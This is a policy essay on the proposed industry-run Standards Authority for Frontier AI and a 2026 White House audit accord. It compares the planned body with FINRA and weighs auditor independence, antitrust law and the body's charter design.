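On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a stronger, US-led standards body for the most advanced AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that he wanted to model it on FINRA, which regulates American brokers under SEC supervision. Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had similar ideas. All three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, and they wanted a body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones.

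OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on Hassabis's idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly asked companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

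Almost everything more specific comes from people who spoke anonymously to The Information for a report on 24 September. They gave the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and said it might launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The fullest summary of their account is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four tasks for the Authority:

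1. Support tests by third parties before a developer releases a model.
2. Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Spell out what the developers' earlier voluntary promises require in practice.
4. Set qualifications for independent auditors and certify them.

The fourth task could have legal effects even if the Authority has no legal powers. Illinois has no procedure for approving the auditors its law requires, so a certificate from the Authority could serve as approval. The companies under audit would then have decided who is qualified to audit them.

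The working group had discussed several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that it had approached Krishnan about the top job, and that he left the White House in June and was earlier a partner at the venture capital firm a16z.

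Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as anyone, but both would have conflicts of interest. METR assesses Anthropic and OpenAI and would presumably want the Authority's certificate. Christiano would be advising on rules for a company that his foundation controls. Either could give up the conflicting role before taking the post, or could step aside from decisions about METR or OpenAI. However, an adviser recused from everything concerning OpenAI would miss much of the work.

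Some of the most important powers are undecided. The working group disagreed about whether the Authority should test models itself, since CAISI already does so, but some members doubted that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests. The group had not settled who could join. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) found no description of how the body would enforce its rules.

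The three companies did not originally plan to go without a government supervisor. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but Stan relays that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have hesitated after two of the country's most powerful executives objected. CNN's sources for the companies' talks, cited in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), also described a split in the industry, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. Anonymous sources also said that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

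Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which cannot compel it to do anything, but opposed a plan that might have forced it to follow rules. Its opposition could reflect a general dislike of regulation, but Meta also had a commercial reason to object, since three of its rivals would have shaped the rules.

By early December 2026 the companies had not announced a charter, a board or a launch.

### How FINRA differs from a private club

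FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Those firms fund it, but much of its power comes from federal securities law.

| Feature | How it works at FINRA | What a private AI body could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors, and firms of different sizes elect their own representatives | All of it |
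| Approval of rules | FINRA files its rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject or amend them | Public comment, but no agency would have to approve the result |
| Membership | The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join | Nothing, since developers could stay out |
| Fees | Firms pay according to revenue, trading and staff numbers | The sliding scale, but only for companies that choose to join |
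| Discipline | FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, which normally ends its brokerage business | Fines that members accept by contract, and expulsion without a ban on selling |
| Appeal | From a hearing panel to a national council, then to the SEC and a federal court | An internal appeal or arbitration |

The other features work mainly because membership is compulsory. A broker pays a fine because it would lose its business if FINRA expelled it. An AI developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models to any customers who didn't mind. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the planned Authority has no equivalent overseer and is unlikely to get one.

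A body with few members would also find it harder to expel one. FINRA has so many members that expelling a single brokerage firm barely affects its income. If three founders paid equal shares of the Standards Authority's costs, it would lose a third of its income and much of its claim to represent the industry by expelling one.

Dealers influenced FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran the Nasdaq stock market, even though it operated under a statute and SEC supervision. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares they almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when competition might have cut it to 12.5. In 1996 the SEC concluded that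 NASD had not properly investigated the dealers' conduct and that dealers had too much influence over its rules and discipline. NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better supervision and to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry.

FINRA's public majority is thus partly a fix made after capture, and an incomplete one, because the board itself appoints the public governors. Christie and Schultz uncovered the dealers' behaviour because they could study detailed records of the quotes. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable records of their safety tests, so academics would find it harder to notice something the Standards Authority had overlooked.

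### The accord of 29 September

Five days after the report about the Standards Authority, President Trump and six companies signed a two-page White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

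1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

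The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties, though *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump also predicted the companies would be "policing each other". Under the four layers, however, each company polices itself with the help of an auditor, and none inspects another.

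The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, in which the companies only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. They set no deadline for the auditor to finish or publish anything.

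Each company hires its own auditor, which is the issuer-pays arrangement again. The White House called the standards "internal", which suggests that each company also writes its own, although the regular meetings could produce a shared one. Under the deadlines, an auditor may start work a month before its client must have any standards. A client short of time might ask the auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be checking its own work.

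Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different assessments. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, so she gains if developers need accredited auditors. METR has assessed Anthropic without payment, and it is unclear whether this counts as what the White House means by hiring an auditor.

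In the hypothetical network-attack case, the leading developer could sign the accord, adopt its own limit of 20 per cent and two hours, and hire the evaluator whose chief tester wants to return to the company, all without breaking any of its promises.

### Speed, expertise and no need for a law

The accord shows how quickly companies can move. The deadline for hiring auditors is only 93 days after the signing, whereas JTC 21 went almost 33 months without producing a standard that the European Commission could cite. The Illinois audits do not start until 2028. A private body could also revise a test within weeks when a new model makes it obsolete, without waiting for national ballots or a legislature.

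The accord achieves this speed partly by leaving each company to settle the difficult questions that delayed JTC 21, such as whose risks count. A body that can tighten a standard in a few weeks can also loosen it just as quickly, perhaps just before one of its founders releases a model.

The developers also have the staff to do the testing. Hassabis wants the industry to fund most of the work because testing at this scale needs scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. An industry body could pay engineers more than CAISI can and borrow computing power from its members.

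Agreement among competitors can also make it easier for each company to be cautious. If one company spends six extra weeks on safety tests, it may lose customers to a rival that does not. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made this argument, saying that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could prevent a "race to the bottom". A common minimum standard works only if each company believes the others are meeting it, so even by the developers' own argument, a credible check is needed.

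The best reason for a private body in the United States is that Congress may pass nothing. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made earlier legislative ideas obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach, according to Duball. In that case, a weak private standard would be better than no federal standard. But it would be worse than none if it discouraged a stronger law, and legislators who hear that the industry is already dealing with the problem may well lose interest. A participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, without necessarily solving the problem.

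### Coverage, cost and competition law

The Standards Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be in the first round, though the standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. The founders could misuse this power by choosing a definition so broad that it burdens smaller rivals, or so narrow that it omits some of their own systems, such as models that a company uses for its research but never sells.

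Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate". Gomez has a stake in the dispute because Cohere competes with all three founders, but smaller competitors are also the most likely to be harmed if he is right. Smaller developers had a similar complaint against the government that summer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that they were unhappy about a voluntary federal framework that officials discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia but did not publish.

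A rule that applies equally to every developer can still burden some more than others. A safety team of 20 is a small expense for Google but may be half the staff of a start-up. Open-weight developers do not see how people use their models, so they cannot report most incidents, and they cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. If the Authority required every developer to keep usage logs and withdraw a dangerous model within a day, it would in effect ban open weights. But the difficulty of recalling a model is also a danger, and it could justify stricter tests before an open release.

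The founders themselves risk violating competition law. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually judge safety standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. After *Allied Tube*, a company cannot count on immunity just because a standard may influence legislation. An agreement on how to test for dangerous cyber skills is fairly safe, since it leaves every company free to compete. An agreement to delay new models for six months would be much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Companies calling for a slowdown describe antitrust law as their main obstacle.

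In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law for ordering its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers. The exchange had given the dealers no notice or hearing and had refused to explain its decision. It was liable even though it was a self-regulatory organisation with duties under a federal statute. The Standards Authority would have no such statute to cite in its defence if it told members to stop dealing with a developer that had failed its tests.

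Austin describes the White House accord as something like a soft antitrust waiver, because the president has approved regular meetings between competitors. She adds that the government can still threaten to prosecute any coordination it dislikes. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), attended the signing, announced an investigation of several signatories the next morning, and soon joined the task force that deals with them.

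The companies would be unwise to rely on the president's approval. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and encouraged their joint purchases of surplus petrol, which kept prices up. The Supreme Court held that officials' approval gave no immunity without authority from Congress. States and injured competitors can also sue, whatever the current administration thinks. Private plaintiffs usually have four years to sue and can claim triple damages.

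### What a charter could fix

Most of these objections concern the Authority's design, and the founders could answer several of them before it opens.

**Coverage.** Suppose the board has 15 members: one from each of the three founders, two from smaller developers, two from open-weight developers and eight from the public. Ordinary standards need eight votes, but changing the definition of a covered model needs ten. The founders could not block either, because the other members have 12 votes. To change the definition, the seven developer members would need three public members, and the public members would need two developer members. Universities, consumer groups and professional bodies could choose the public members, since a board that chooses its own public members may pick agreeable ones. The definition should depend on what a model can do and include models that a company uses only internally.

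**Cost.** If the Authority needs $60 million a year and six members split it equally, each pays $10 million, which is a fifth of revenue for a company with $50 million in annual revenue. If they instead pay in proportion to revenue, and their combined revenue is $100 billion, that company pays $30,000. The largest members would then supply nearly all the money and could threaten to withhold it, so the charter should make members pay several years in advance, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. The charter could also give small developers free use of the Authority's test software and set duties that open-weight developers can carry out, such as testing thoroughly before release and providing a public address for incident reports.

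**Antitrust.** Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, if a standards organisation notifies the government of its work, plaintiffs can generally recover only their actual losses rather than triple damages, and courts must weigh the benefits of its standards. To qualify, the organisation's procedures must provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus, so the founders have a selfish reason to adopt many of the terms their critics want. The act does not protect the companies that take part in the organisation, so the charter would still have to keep prices, release dates and product plans out of meetings and leave decisions about the pace of development to each company or to a government. The founders could also ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge the plan, though its answer would not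 stop a competitor from suing.

Even if auditors were certified, a developer could still choose the most lenient one on the list. The Authority could prevent this by having a panel with no developers on it assign the auditors. Its certification committee should exclude anyone who works for an auditor, and its standards staff should not decide whether a particular model passes. If METR's chief executive became the scientific adviser, someone else would have to judge METR's application.

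**Enforcement.** Members could deposit money with an independent trustee and agree by contract to lose it if they break a rule. The Authority could publish adverse findings without members' consent and require each member to state publicly that it follows the standards. The FTC can treat a company's broken public promise as deception, and many state attorneys general have similar powers, so this requirement can give a private standard some legal force. State enforcement would be an important second route while the FTC's chairman also sits on the White House task force.

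A member could still resign when it expects a bad result. The charter could require a year's notice and let the Authority finish and publish any assessment already under way. But the charter cannot bind a company that never joins, whether Meta, Cohere or a new competitor. The founders could promise to place the Authority under a public supervisor as soon as Congress creates one, and not to oppose the bill that would create it.

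In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation probably can't put a company out of business without government review first. If Congress later made membership of the Standards Authority compulsory, it would need to give an agency the power to review expulsions before they took effect, and enough technical staff to challenge the Authority's judgment.
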